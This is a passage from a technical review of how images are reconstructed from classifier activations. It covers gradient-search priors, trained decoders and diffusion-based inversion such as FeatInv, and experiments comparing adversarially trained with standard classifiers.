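$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

Each $P_r$ is a small image of $r \times r$ pixels, which the method enlarges to full size before adding it to the others. The $\tanh$ function keeps the result within the valid brightness range. The search adjusts all the $P_r$ at the same time.

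The finest layer alone could represent any image, so the method does not exclude noise, just as Fourier coefficients do not, but it makes smooth changes faster. Suppose a row of four pixels is the sum of a fine layer with four values and a coarse layer with one. If the gradient is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, the coarse value's gradient is the sum, 4, and each pixel moves by $1 + 4 = 5$ times the step size. If the gradient is $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the sum is 0 and each pixel moves by only the step size. With many resolutions, changes in the same direction over large areas speed up the most. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why this works so well.

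The method was applied to CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes and turns a picture or a caption into a vector of 512 numbers. The goal was a picture whose vector points in the same direction as a target vector. Each of the 100 search steps averaged over 32 copies of the image with random shifts and added noise, and usually over three versions of CLIP. In a visual comparison, optimising the pixels directly gave noise. Using the shifted copies and several versions of CLIP gave some structure, and also optimising at several resolutions gave a coherent picture. When the target was the vector of an existing picture, the search recovered the main elements of the scene, its layout and its colours from 512 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the original picture.

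Fort and Whitaker showed selected examples and reported no benchmark scores or user study. They noted that results varied between runs and that some versions of CLIP worked badly for no obvious reason. They concluded that networks trained only to recognise images contain much of the knowledge needed to generate them. The examples support this for CLIP, which was trained on captions that cover far more than a list of classes, but they are weaker evidence about an ordinary classifier with 1,000 labels.

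### Patterns that a prior removes

Matching experiments show fairly directly what information a layer discards, whatever prior the search used. Maximisation experiments show less, because the image's appearance depends as much on the constraints as on the unit. Under different constraints, the same network can produce an image that looks like static or one that looks like a gorilla.

The constraints may also remove patterns the network uses. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops, noise and mask, the average logit rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that images may have to depart from the spectrum of photographs to show everything relevant about a network, including features it should not rely on. Fort and Whitaker give an unintended example. They subtracted the vector for "Optical Character Recognition" from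 the target to keep written words out of their pictures. Without that correction, the search tended to spell out the caption, which suggests that CLIP's output responds strongly to writing. The correction removed the evidence of this response from the pictures.

Mahendran and Vedaldi argued in 2016 that images found by gradient search are more informative without patterns that never occur in photographs. They reasoned that people use these networks on natural images, and that training leaves a network's behaviour on anything else essentially unspecified. If static excites the "starfish" unit but never occurs in a photograph, it plays no part in how the network recognises starfish.

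This is a good reply for patterns that are absent from photographs. It doesn't cover fine textures and sharp edges, which photographs contain but smoothing penalties suppress, or written words, which are common in photographs. It also doesn't help anyone who needs to know how a network will respond to images an attacker has altered. A prior only approximates the set of natural images, so it may exclude some patterns that occur in natural images.

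Varying the prior and seeing what remains is a partial check on which features of an image come from the network. Many of Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions had large green areas. Their smoothing penalty treated all colours alike, and the green persisted as they weakened it, including in reconstructions of ten further photographs with no green in them, so they concluded that it was a property of the network. The check cannot show that the recognisable shapes in most of these images come from the network, because in a standard classifier those shapes are the first things to disappear into noise as the prior weakens. The noise is much less common in classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples.

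## Images produced by trained decoders and generative models

In a gradient search, the researcher writes the prior by hand, for example as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. A decoder is a second network that learns from photographs how to turn activations back into images. Its images usually look more natural, partly because it has learned things about photographs that the classifier's activations may not contain.

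### Why a decoder returns an average

To train a decoder, researchers feed many photographs $x_i$ through a classifier with fixed weights and record the activations $\phi_i$ of one layer. They then adjust the decoder's weights $w$ to bring its output close to each photograph:

$$\min_w \sum_i \|x_i - f(\phi_i; w)\|^2.$$

The decoder gives one output for all the pre-images of $\phi$. The output with the smallest expected squared error is their average, $\mathbb{E}[x \mid \phi]$. For the three-pixel unit with $h = 0.5$, if all images are equally common, the average is $(0.75, 0.75, 0.5)$. The third pixel is mid-grey because its value doesn't affect the unit's activation.

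Averaging also causes blur. Suppose the activations show that an image has black and white stripes, but not which stripes are black. A decoder that picks one arrangement has a squared error of 0 per pixel when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, or 0.5 on average. Uniform grey, the average of the two arrangements, always has an error of 0.25, so training favours it even though no photograph in the set looks like that.

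In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox used this method on AlexNet and on older, hand-designed descriptions of images. They computed the hand-designed descriptions from greyscale copies of the photographs, so all the colour in the decoders' pictures came from what the decoders had learned about photographs. The colours were often right for sky, sea, grass and trees, but they were occasionally wrong, and some areas, including some people, were left grey.

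### What AlexNet's upper layers hold

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each of AlexNet's eight layers. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers resembled the original photographs but had less fine detail at higher layers. Reconstruction error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. The decoder for the 1,000 logits still recovered the colours and the rough position of large objects.

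Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient searches had failed to recover colour and position from the same layers. A search can end at any image whose activations roughly match, whereas a decoder estimates what photographs with those activations have in common. If position has only a small effect on the activations, a search can get it wrong and still match them closely, while a decoder trained on all of ImageNet can learn the relationship. The upper layers had therefore kept more information than the searches recovered.

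For comparison, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's to reproduce images. Reconstructions from the last convolutional layer became almost perfect, and those from the fully connected layers improved a great deal. The layers were large enough to hold much more information about the image, so training the ordinary network to classify caused much of its information loss.

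They also changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple. AlexNet labelled the red version "pomegranate", the green one "Granny Smith apple" and the blue one "croquet ball", each with over 90% confidence. The decoder recovered the colour from the logits in each case, mainly from the scores of unlikely classes. Setting the five highest logits to zero did little harm to the reconstruction, but keeping only those five made it much worse. Since the label depends only on which logit is highest, most of the information about the picture was in scores that did not determine the label.

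### Sharper images and a check by re-encoding

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) trains the decoder with two loss terms in addition to the pixel error. One compares the activations that the reconstruction and the photograph produce in a fixed network. The other is an adversarial loss, in which another network learns to tell reconstructions from photographs while the decoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

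With only the pixel error and the adversarial loss, the pictures were sharp but showed objects that were not in the original. Any realistic picture that roughly fits the blurry average satisfies both terms, so sharpness is not evidence that the details are right.

Feeding a reconstruction back into the classifier shows how closely the resulting activations match the recorded ones. The table gives the results for AlexNet's first fully connected layer as percentages of the average distance between two different photographs.

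| Method | Error in pixels (%) | Error in activations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient search | 80 | 19 |
| Decoder trained on pixel error only | 46 | 79 |
| Decoder trained with all three terms | 55 | 48 |

The blurry images were closest to the photographs in pixels, but AlexNet responded to them very differently. An average of several pre-images may not be a pre-image. Training with the combined loss did fairly well on both measures, although this loss rewarded similar activations in a lower layer of AlexNet. When the activation term used a network trained on video instead, the activation error was 57%, still well below 79%.

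Dosovitskiy and Brox also encoded and decoded images repeatedly. With the combined loss, the picture changed little over several rounds, but with the pixel error alone it quickly drifted from the original.

### Searching inside a generator

A decoder can also serve as the prior for activation maximisation. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took one of these sharper decoders as an image generator $G$ and searched over its input $y$ instead of over pixels:

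$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; \Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\|.$$

Here $\Phi_h$ is the activation of the target unit $h$. The gradient passes from the unit through the picture to $y$, and the weights of both networks stay fixed. The search also keeps each number in $y$ within a range typical of real photographs. The search can return only pictures that $G$ can produce, which rules out most noise.

The images showed whole objects in natural colours and looked far more realistic than earlier feature visualisations. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that even the output units had learned a great deal about the overall structure of objects, although Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had suggested the opposite in their earlier work on fooling images. Because the generator might have supplied this structure, Nguyen and colleagues ran a control.

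Three new classifiers had the same design as the original, but each had 2,000 classes: the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered version of each. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The generator stayed the same and had learned only from ordinary photographs. Pictures generated for the altered-class units nevertheless showed cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary-class units were often coherent, naturally coloured and sharp.

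The classifier can therefore make the image differ from what the generator would normally produce. But these classifiers had to distinguish whole objects from cut-up ones, which encouraged them to learn how the parts fit together. An ordinary classifier may be able to do its task without learning this. The control shows that the method can display structure a classifier has learned, but not that the generator omits structure that doesn't affect the classifier's response.

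Image quality also depended on which classifier the generator was paired with. The generator had learned to invert a close copy of AlexNet, and its images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a ResNet, although both are better classifiers than AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the difference in architecture may be responsible, or that gradients pass less well through deeper networks. They chose their settings to produce the best-looking images and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

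### Many images for one set of activations

A single reconstruction does not show which of its details the activations determined. Rombach, Esser and Ommer, in *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020), generated many images from the same activations. Details that vary between these images are information the layer has discarded. A detail that stays constant may be information the layer has kept, but this is weaker evidence because the generator also repeats anything its training photographs nearly always share, such as green grass.

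In FaceNet, a face-recognition network, head pose varied more between samples from deeper layers, but glasses remained in samples from every layer. Rombach and colleagues then altered single attributes of photographs and measured how far FaceNet's output moved. Changing the glasses moved it by 1.00 on average, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for hair colour, beard, age or smile, which supports the view that FaceNet's output depends on glasses. When they gave a standard ResNet patches of pure texture, the samples showed whole objects of the matching class. The network's activations did not distinguish the texture from the object, and the generator added the rest of the object.

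*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses a stronger generator, the pretrained text-to-image model MiniSD. MiniSD is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. The method keeps MiniSD's weights fixed and attaches a ControlNet, a trainable copy of some of its blocks whose outputs are added to those of the originals. The ControlNet receives the classifier's last activations that still have a spatial layout, which in ResNet50 form a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The method enlarges this grid to 32 by 32, and a small convolutional network converts it to the 320 channels that MiniSD uses. The text prompt specifies only that the image should be of good quality, not what it should show.

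Neukirch and colleagues trained one ControlNet for each of three classifiers and reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs with each. They passed the reconstructions back through the classifier and measured the cosine similarity between the new and the recorded activations, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They also checked how often the classifier's label stayed the same. For comparison, they trained versions that received only the average of the grid over all positions. In a separate test, they gave MiniSD only the name of each class.

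| Classifier | Full grid: cosine similarity | Full grid: same label | Averaged grid: cosine similarity | Averaged grid: same label | Class name only: correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.09 | 22% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 0.18 | 18% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 0.14 | 23% | 72% |

Reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely followed the layout, colours and fine details of the photographs, and Neukirch and colleagues describe the match as very good. Those from ResNet50 usually had the right content in the right place but less accurate colours and textures. The FID (lower is better) was between 7 and 12 with the full grid and between 26 and 36 with the averaged one. The images also transferred between classifiers. For example, ResNet50 gave the original label to 77% of the images made from SwinV2's activations.

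Agreement on the label is a weak check. In the last column, an image generated from the class name alone scores about as well, though it is not based on any particular photograph. Cosine similarity is a stricter check, and a value of 0.61 still means an angle of about 52 degrees between the two sets of activations.

These classifiers average the grid before computing their logits, so the average contains everything that determines the label. Yet images made from it kept the label less than a quarter of the time. The decoder failed to use the information available, so a poor reconstruction does not prove that a layer has lost information. Conversely, the full grid contains information about position that the classifier discards when it averages. Shuffling the positions would spoil the reconstruction but leave the label unchanged.

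FeatInv can also show the effect of editing activations. Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's activations for photographs of indigo buntings into components, reduced one component to a quarter of its size, and generated images before and after the edit using the same random noise. Depending on the component, the edit changed the sky, the bird's head and breast, or the branches. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) do something similar with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. An edit may produce activations that no photograph would, and Neukirch and colleagues note that their method cannot detect this.

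### Comparing encoders and rotating their features

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) uses decoders to compare vision encoders, networks that turn images into features for other systems to use. It focuses on SigLIP and SigLIP2, two relatives of CLIP that share the same architecture. SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions, predict hidden parts of images and produce consistent outputs for different views of the same image.

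The decoder has four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the result to full size. It was trained on 115,000 photographs to minimise squared pixel error. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the encoder outputs 768 numbers at each of 14 by 14 positions. That makes 150,528 numbers, the same as the number of pixel values in the image, so any loss of information is not caused by the encoder outputting too few numbers.

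Allakhverdov and colleagues scored each reconstruction by feeding it and the original photograph to CLIP or SigLIP2 and measuring the cosine similarity of the outputs. SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes tested, with $p < 0.01$ for every comparison. Scoring with SigLIP2 might favour its own features, but scoring with CLIP gave the same ranking. The two encoders being compared were also trained on different data, one English and the other multilingual, so their training tasks may not explain the whole difference. Among other encoders, higher input resolution and training on image-based tasks were associated with better reconstructions.

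The decoder also made it possible to see how the features represent colour. Allakhverdov and colleagues took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue channels of each, and computed the features before and after. They then looked for a single matrix $Q$ that turns the first set of features into the second, with

$$f^*_{k,l} = Q f_{k,l}, \qquad Q^\top Q = I, \qquad QQ = I.$$

Here $f_{k,l}$ is the vector of 768 numbers at position $(k,l)$. The first condition on $Q$ makes it orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them. The second means that applying $Q$ twice restores the original vectors, as swapping two channels twice restores a photograph. Multiplying the features of new photographs by $Q$ and then decoding them produced pictures with red and blue exchanged. These looked almost identical to pictures decoded from the features of photographs whose red and blue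 channels had been swapped.

Because $Q$ was found without using the decoder, the result is good evidence that the encoder represents this change of colour in a simple, consistent way. A second matrix, learned from photographs with 10% less blue, removed more blue with each application. A third turned the features of greyscale pictures into those of coloured ones, and worked well for skin, grass and sky. It encoded typical colours learned from pairs of photographs, so it could supply plausible colours but not recover the true ones.

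Decoders have improved much since AlexNet. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports that decoders for frozen encoders such as DINOv2 reconstruct images at least as well as SD-VAE, a model built to compress and restore them.

 

*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) adds that combining an encoder's last few layers helps, because the frozen encoders themselves retain low-level detail.

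### Detail that the activations never held

When researchers reconstruct what people see from their brain activity, a strong generator can make the results misleading. According to *Phantom Evidence* (2026), the brain signal may contribute no more than the category of the picture, while the generator fills in the rest. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) notes that researchers obtained convincing pictures even from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best result.

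As a control, Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded random classifier activations, drawing each one independently from its usual range. Random activations for the fully connected layers produced somewhat realistic images, even though the activations did not come from any photograph.

A recovery check gives a method the exact features of a known picture and tests whether it returns that picture. *Seeing Without Seeing* reports that inversion by matching features passes this check, while text-guided methods return pictures that have a similar meaning but look different.

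Re-encoding a generated image cannot show which details came from the activations and which the generator added, because many inputs can match the same activations, as *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) points out. For example, a generator could add a red collar to a dog, and the image would still match if the layer doesn't encode collars. Generating several images would reveal the addition if the collar appeared in only some of them.

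### Inverting a language model's activations

Sampling many inputs also works for text. In *InverseScope*, Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025) trained a generator to write sentences that produce nearly the same activation in a language model as a given sentence does. If "John is a doctor" yields "Mary is a doctor" and "Alice is a doctor", the activation may represent the profession but not the name. To test such a hypothesis, they measured how often the generated sentences shared the proposed property with the original. They also ran each sentence through the model and rejected it if its activation was too far from the target. They rejected 3.5% of sentences, compared with 10.2% for an earlier method. In one task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When A and B went to the store, A gave a drink to". Earlier research had already found that the five components that most consistently preserved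 the right name were important for the task. Luo and colleagues report that the method is reliable only for inputs of tens of tokens, and that people still have to propose the hypotheses.

### Information present and information used

A successful decoder shows that a layer's activations, together with general knowledge of photographs, are enough to recover some property of the input, but the classifier may not use that property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

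Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what can be decoded from activations with what affects the output in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten black shapes. They trained linear probes, which are very simple decoders, to read the count from the activations at individual positions. They also copied activations computed for one image, such as one with two shapes, into the computation for another, such as one with a single shape, and checked whether the network's answer changed.

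In the final layers, probes decoded the count from activations at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate at these positions, yet copying the activations could change the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang found the same pattern in 20 pairs of images, using one small network and an artificial task. Even this small experiment shows that accurate decoding does not guarantee that copying the activations will change the answer, or vice versa.

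The test for whether a label depends on some information is to change that information and see whether the label changes, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also recommends. For the apple, this would mean altering the activations that carry its colour, without altering its shape, and checking whether the label "Granny Smith apple" changes. Dosovitskiy and Brox's recoloured photographs show that AlexNet's label depends on colour, but they do not show which of the activations read by their decoder are responsible.

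## Experiments comparing adversarially trained and standard classifiers

From 2018, a group at MIT varied the classifier's training instead of improving the priors or decoders used to make the picture. They kept the search as simple as possible. Searches that produced noise with a standard classifier produced recognisable animals with an adversarially trained one.

### Gradients that trace outlines

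In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels as an image. They did this for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs regrouped into nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "fish". They rescaled the gradient values and clipped extreme ones, but did no other processing. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the input image.

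They then started from a test photograph and followed the gradient, changing the pixels step by step to raise the loss while staying within a fixed distance of the original. Distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The limit was 40 in this experiment, compared with 1 in adversarial training on Restricted ImageNet. The result looked like the same photograph with noise on it when the network was standard, but often looked like an example of another class when the network was robust.

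Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments "only exploratory", and their evidence was pictures for readers to judge by eye. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that networks made robust by other methods behave similarly, but adds that claims about their likeness to human vision rest mostly on such visualisations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) instead measured how similar each gradient was to a separate estimate of how the image would have to change to become more typical of the data. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell.

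### Inversion without an image prior

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, applied the comparison to inversion in the strict sense. They took a target photograph $x_2$ and a starting image $x_1$, and looked for a change $\delta$ to the starting image that would reproduce the target's activations:

$$x' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \; \|\Phi(x_1 + \delta) - \Phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

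$\Phi$ is the activations of the layer just before the logits, which has 2,048 units in the ResNet-50 networks. The objective is Mahendran and Vedaldi's without the penalty on unnatural images. The search ran for 10,000 steps. The size of $\delta$ was limited to 1,000, but two images of 224 by 224 pixels can differ by at most about 388, so the limit had no effect.

The robust network was trained against changes of up to 3 on the same scale. A change of 3, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, moves each value by less than 1% of the brightness range.

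Engstrom and colleagues chose targets at random from the test photographs and started from either Gaussian noise or an unrelated photograph. The robust network's reconstructions matched the target's main features, though not its exact appearance, regardless of the starting image. The standard network's reconstructions mostly resembled the starting image, and those that started from noise showed nothing meaningful. Results on the full ImageNet were nearly identical.

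For the standard network, the search found images whose activations nearly matched the target's. The pictures are therefore approximate pre-images, not signs of a failed search, and they show that very different photographs can produce almost the same activations in the network's last layers.

A further experiment limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. In the standard network, a small change was enough to come close to the target's activations. In the robust network, the search could not come close until the limit was far above 3, the limit used in training. Training against changes of up to 3 does not guarantee this result, since a slightly larger change might have been enough. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that two images may need similar content to have similar activations in a robust network. The experiment does not prove this, because a gradient search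 can miss a nearby match.

Inversion also worked for images unlike anything in the training set. Engstrom and colleagues took the network trained on the nine animal classes and inverted its activations for photographs from other ImageNet classes and for structured random patterns. The results consistently resembled their targets, so the activations contained information that was unnecessary for telling the nine classes apart. They also averaged the activations of two photographs in varying proportions. Inverting these mixtures produced plausible intermediate pictures, whereas blending the pixels produced two faint, overlapping images.

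The search used no image prior, but the paper's title describes robustness itself as a prior. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes that people also ignore, which rules out many noisy patterns before the search begins. A smoothing penalty hides patterns that the network still responds to, while adversarial training reduces the response itself. The resulting image therefore shows more accurately what the network responds to.

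### Maximising single units

Engstrom and colleagues also maximised the activations of individual units in the same layer, using 200 steps and no penalty. A given unit of the robust network produced the same recognisable concept from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also showed that concept. Units of the standard network produced abstract patterns or something close to the starting image. Jitter and random rotations improved the images from VGG16, another standard network, but they remained much harder to recognise than those from the robust network.

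Engstrom and colleagues edited photographs by raising one unit's activation and stopping the search early, as soon as that activation exceeded all the others in the layer. This added stripes or red limbs to an animal while leaving the rest of the picture recognisable.

### Generating and editing images with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same property to generate and edit images. To generate an image of a class, they sampled a blurry starting image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of that class, then took 60 gradient steps to lower the classifier's loss for the class label.

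The results were compared with those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, on two measures. The first, the Inception Score, is high when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the collection. The second is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower is better.

| Images | CIFAR-10: Inception Score | ImageNet: Inception Score | ImageNet: FID |
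|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN on Inception Score but did much worse on FID. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. An image optimised to get a confident label from one classifier therefore tends to get one from the classifier used to compute the Inception Score, so the FID is the better guide to realism here.

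The ImageNet classifier that produced these images labelled only 45% of photographs correctly, so a network can produce detailed images of its classes without being good at classifying photographs. The starting image already had the typical colours and coarse layout of its class, so not everything in the final image came from the classifier. The scores compare the method with other generators, not with a standard classifier, so they don't measure how much adversarial training contributed.

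With small changes to the objective, the same procedure filled in missing patches of photographs, turned sketches into animals and sharpened small images. The sharpened images improved on ordinary interpolation mostly in visible detail, and scored 21.53 decibels against 21.30 on a standard measure of pixel accuracy.

Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to separate horses from zebras, then edited images to turn one animal into the other by raising the score of the opposite class. This worked with a classifier trained to resist changes of limited total size. With one trained to resist changes limited separately at each pixel, turning a zebra into a horse went wrong, apparently because the network associated "horse" with blue sky. This failure was more informative about the classifier than many of the successful edits, because it suggested that robust training had not stopped the network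 from relying on the background. Someone could test this by changing the sky in real photographs.

Robust classifiers are still used in image generation. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier to steer images towards a chosen class. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) trains one network on clean, adversarial and generated images together, to make it accurate, robust and able to generate images.

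### Reconstructing images from logits

A robust classifier's inversions could be better because its gradients guide the search more effectively or because its activations contain more information about the image. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, separated these explanations by training a generator to turn logits into images. The generator doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so any advantage for the robust classifier must come from its logits.

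Teterwak and colleagues trained one generator for a robust ResNet-152 and another for a standard one. Each generator was a version of BigGAN that produced 64-by-64-pixel images from 1,000 logits and a vector of random noise. The adversarial loss also penalised images that did not fit the logits.

Reconstructions from both networks captured colours, textures and backgrounds, but those from the robust network had clearer objects. Four people each compared 64 pairs of reconstructions with the original images, and chose the robust network's as closer 76.5% of the time. The average distance from the original under LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, was 0.314 for the robust network and 0.376 for the standard one.

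Teterwak and colleagues also passed reconstructions back through the classifier and checked whether it gave them the same label as the original.

| Original photograph | Robust ResNet-152: same label | Standard ResNet-152: same label |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 54% | 49.3% |
| Misclassified | 35% | 29.9% |

Human judges preferred the robust network's reconstructions by more than three to one, but by the classifiers' own labels those reconstructions were at best slightly more faithful. These gaps of about five percentage points are also uncertain, because the test used only 500 photographs, from 50 classes, divided between the two rows. Even if all 500 had been in the first row, sampling error on the difference would be about three points, treating the two percentages as independent. Both classifiers changed their label for roughly half of the reconstructions of photographs they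 had classified correctly.

When Teterwak and colleagues kept the logits fixed and changed the generator's noise, the reconstructed images varied less for the adversarially trained (robust) classifier than for the standard one. Multiplying all the robust classifier's logits by a constant changed almost nothing but contrast and sharpness, while for the standard classifier it also changed some of the content. The robust classifier's logits also gave substantially better reconstructions of digits, clothes and CIFAR-100 images, although both the classifier and the generator were trained only on ImageNet.

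Teterwak and colleagues concluded that robust logits contain more information about the image than standard logits do. Their results show that the generator they used could recover more from robust logits, but standard logits might contain as much information in a form that is harder to decode. In FeatInv, some decoders likewise failed to use information that was available to them.

### More architectures

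The MIT experiments mainly used ResNet-50. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, ran the same kind of inversion on seven convolutional architectures at several levels of robustness, with 10,000 target photographs and starting images from other classes. In their examples from VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, as in the MIT experiments, the standard networks returned something almost identical to the starting image, while the robust ones added parts of the target. When the target was a photograph of a fish against a dark background, the robust networks added fins and texture but not the background.

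Klabunde and colleagues tested whether robust networks all become alike, as earlier work had proposed. If they do, images reconstructed from one network would help explain the others. As robustness increased, pairs of equally robust networks agreed more often on the labels of images reconstructed from one of them, but less often on the labels of ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, the activations before the last layer became more alike, and new last layers trained on these activations agreed more, so the differences seemed to arise mainly in how the last layer turns activations into labels. A reconstructed image may therefore help show how other robust networks represent a picture, but it is less useful for predicting how they will label it.

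*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) describes feature inversion as less explored for transformers than for convolutional networks. It adapts the set-up of Engstrom and colleagues to DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and adds an image prior. However, it compares two designs rather than standard and adversarial training.

### A robust network explains only itself

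Adversarial training produces a different network, so clear pictures reconstructed from a robust classifier do not show what a standard classifier with the same architecture responds to. On clean ImageNet photographs, Engstrom and colleagues' standard network was 76.13% accurate and their robust one 57.90%. On Restricted ImageNet, the figures were 98.01% and 92.39%.

Tsipras and colleagues gave a simple mathematical example in which the two kinds of classifier have to use different features. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One feature, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. A standard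 classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 turns the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of $x_1$, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have both advantages here. If its ordinary accuracy is $1-\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

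$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where $p$ is the reliability of $x_1$. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy keeps at most 19% under attack.

In this example, maximising the robust classifier's score would change only $x_1$, giving a clear picture of a feature that the standard classifier may ignore entirely. Real photographs need not follow this model, but the objection requires only that the two classifiers use some different features, and the difference between their inversions is evidence that they do. The transfer tests of Klabunde and colleagues do not show that findings about robust classifiers apply to standard ones, because they compared only networks at the same level of robustness. Klabunde and colleagues warn that very robust networks may not be comparable to the ones in wide use.

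The best response is to use the adversarially trained network for the real task, so that the reconstructed images come from the classifier that makes the decisions. However, that network may not be accurate enough for the task. Teterwak and colleagues recommend adversarial training for classifiers that must handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

### The present cost in accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, with standard ones. The 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean photographs than standard models of the same architecture. The true gap may be larger, because for some architectures the standard model was trained with an older recipe when a better one existed. The ten most robust ImageNet models averaged 77.94% clean accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the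 best standard model of any design and 82.5% for the median standard model trained without extra data.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by an amount that depends on the network and on the strength of the attack used in training. In experiments by Klabunde and colleagues, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1% when it was trained against changes of size 0.25, and to 62.8% at size 3. The accuracy of a much wider version fell only from 77.9% to 69.7% at size 3. For XCiT transformers, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a loss of about ten percentage points.

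Recent robust networks can be more accurate than the standard network of Engstrom and colleagues. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list a robust Swin-L, a large transformer, with 79.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.3% under a strong attack. A robust network can now match the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 2019, but choosing one still means giving up a good deal of accuracy compared with the best available networks. Bunzel suggests that losing two points may be reasonable in exchange for robustness, while losing ten may make a model unusable.

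Robust classifiers do not necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust classifiers (two convolutional networks and two transformers) confidently disagreed, such as one answering "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their answers 48.6–51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it, while the majority answer of other participants matched 85.0–86.8% of the time. No classifier matched people much more often than the others, although the average over the four had to be 50% because exactly one of each pair could match any given answer.

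Reznik and colleagues also showed the same pictures to 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. On average, these classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with participants more often. The study included no standard networks, so it does not show whether adversarial training helped or hurt. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a classifier's answers only within a small distance of natural photographs. An inversion that starts from noise and runs for 10,000 steps passes far outside that region, so the training guarantee alone does not explain why the results are recognisable.

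## Experiments with noise-trained and noise-averaged classifiers

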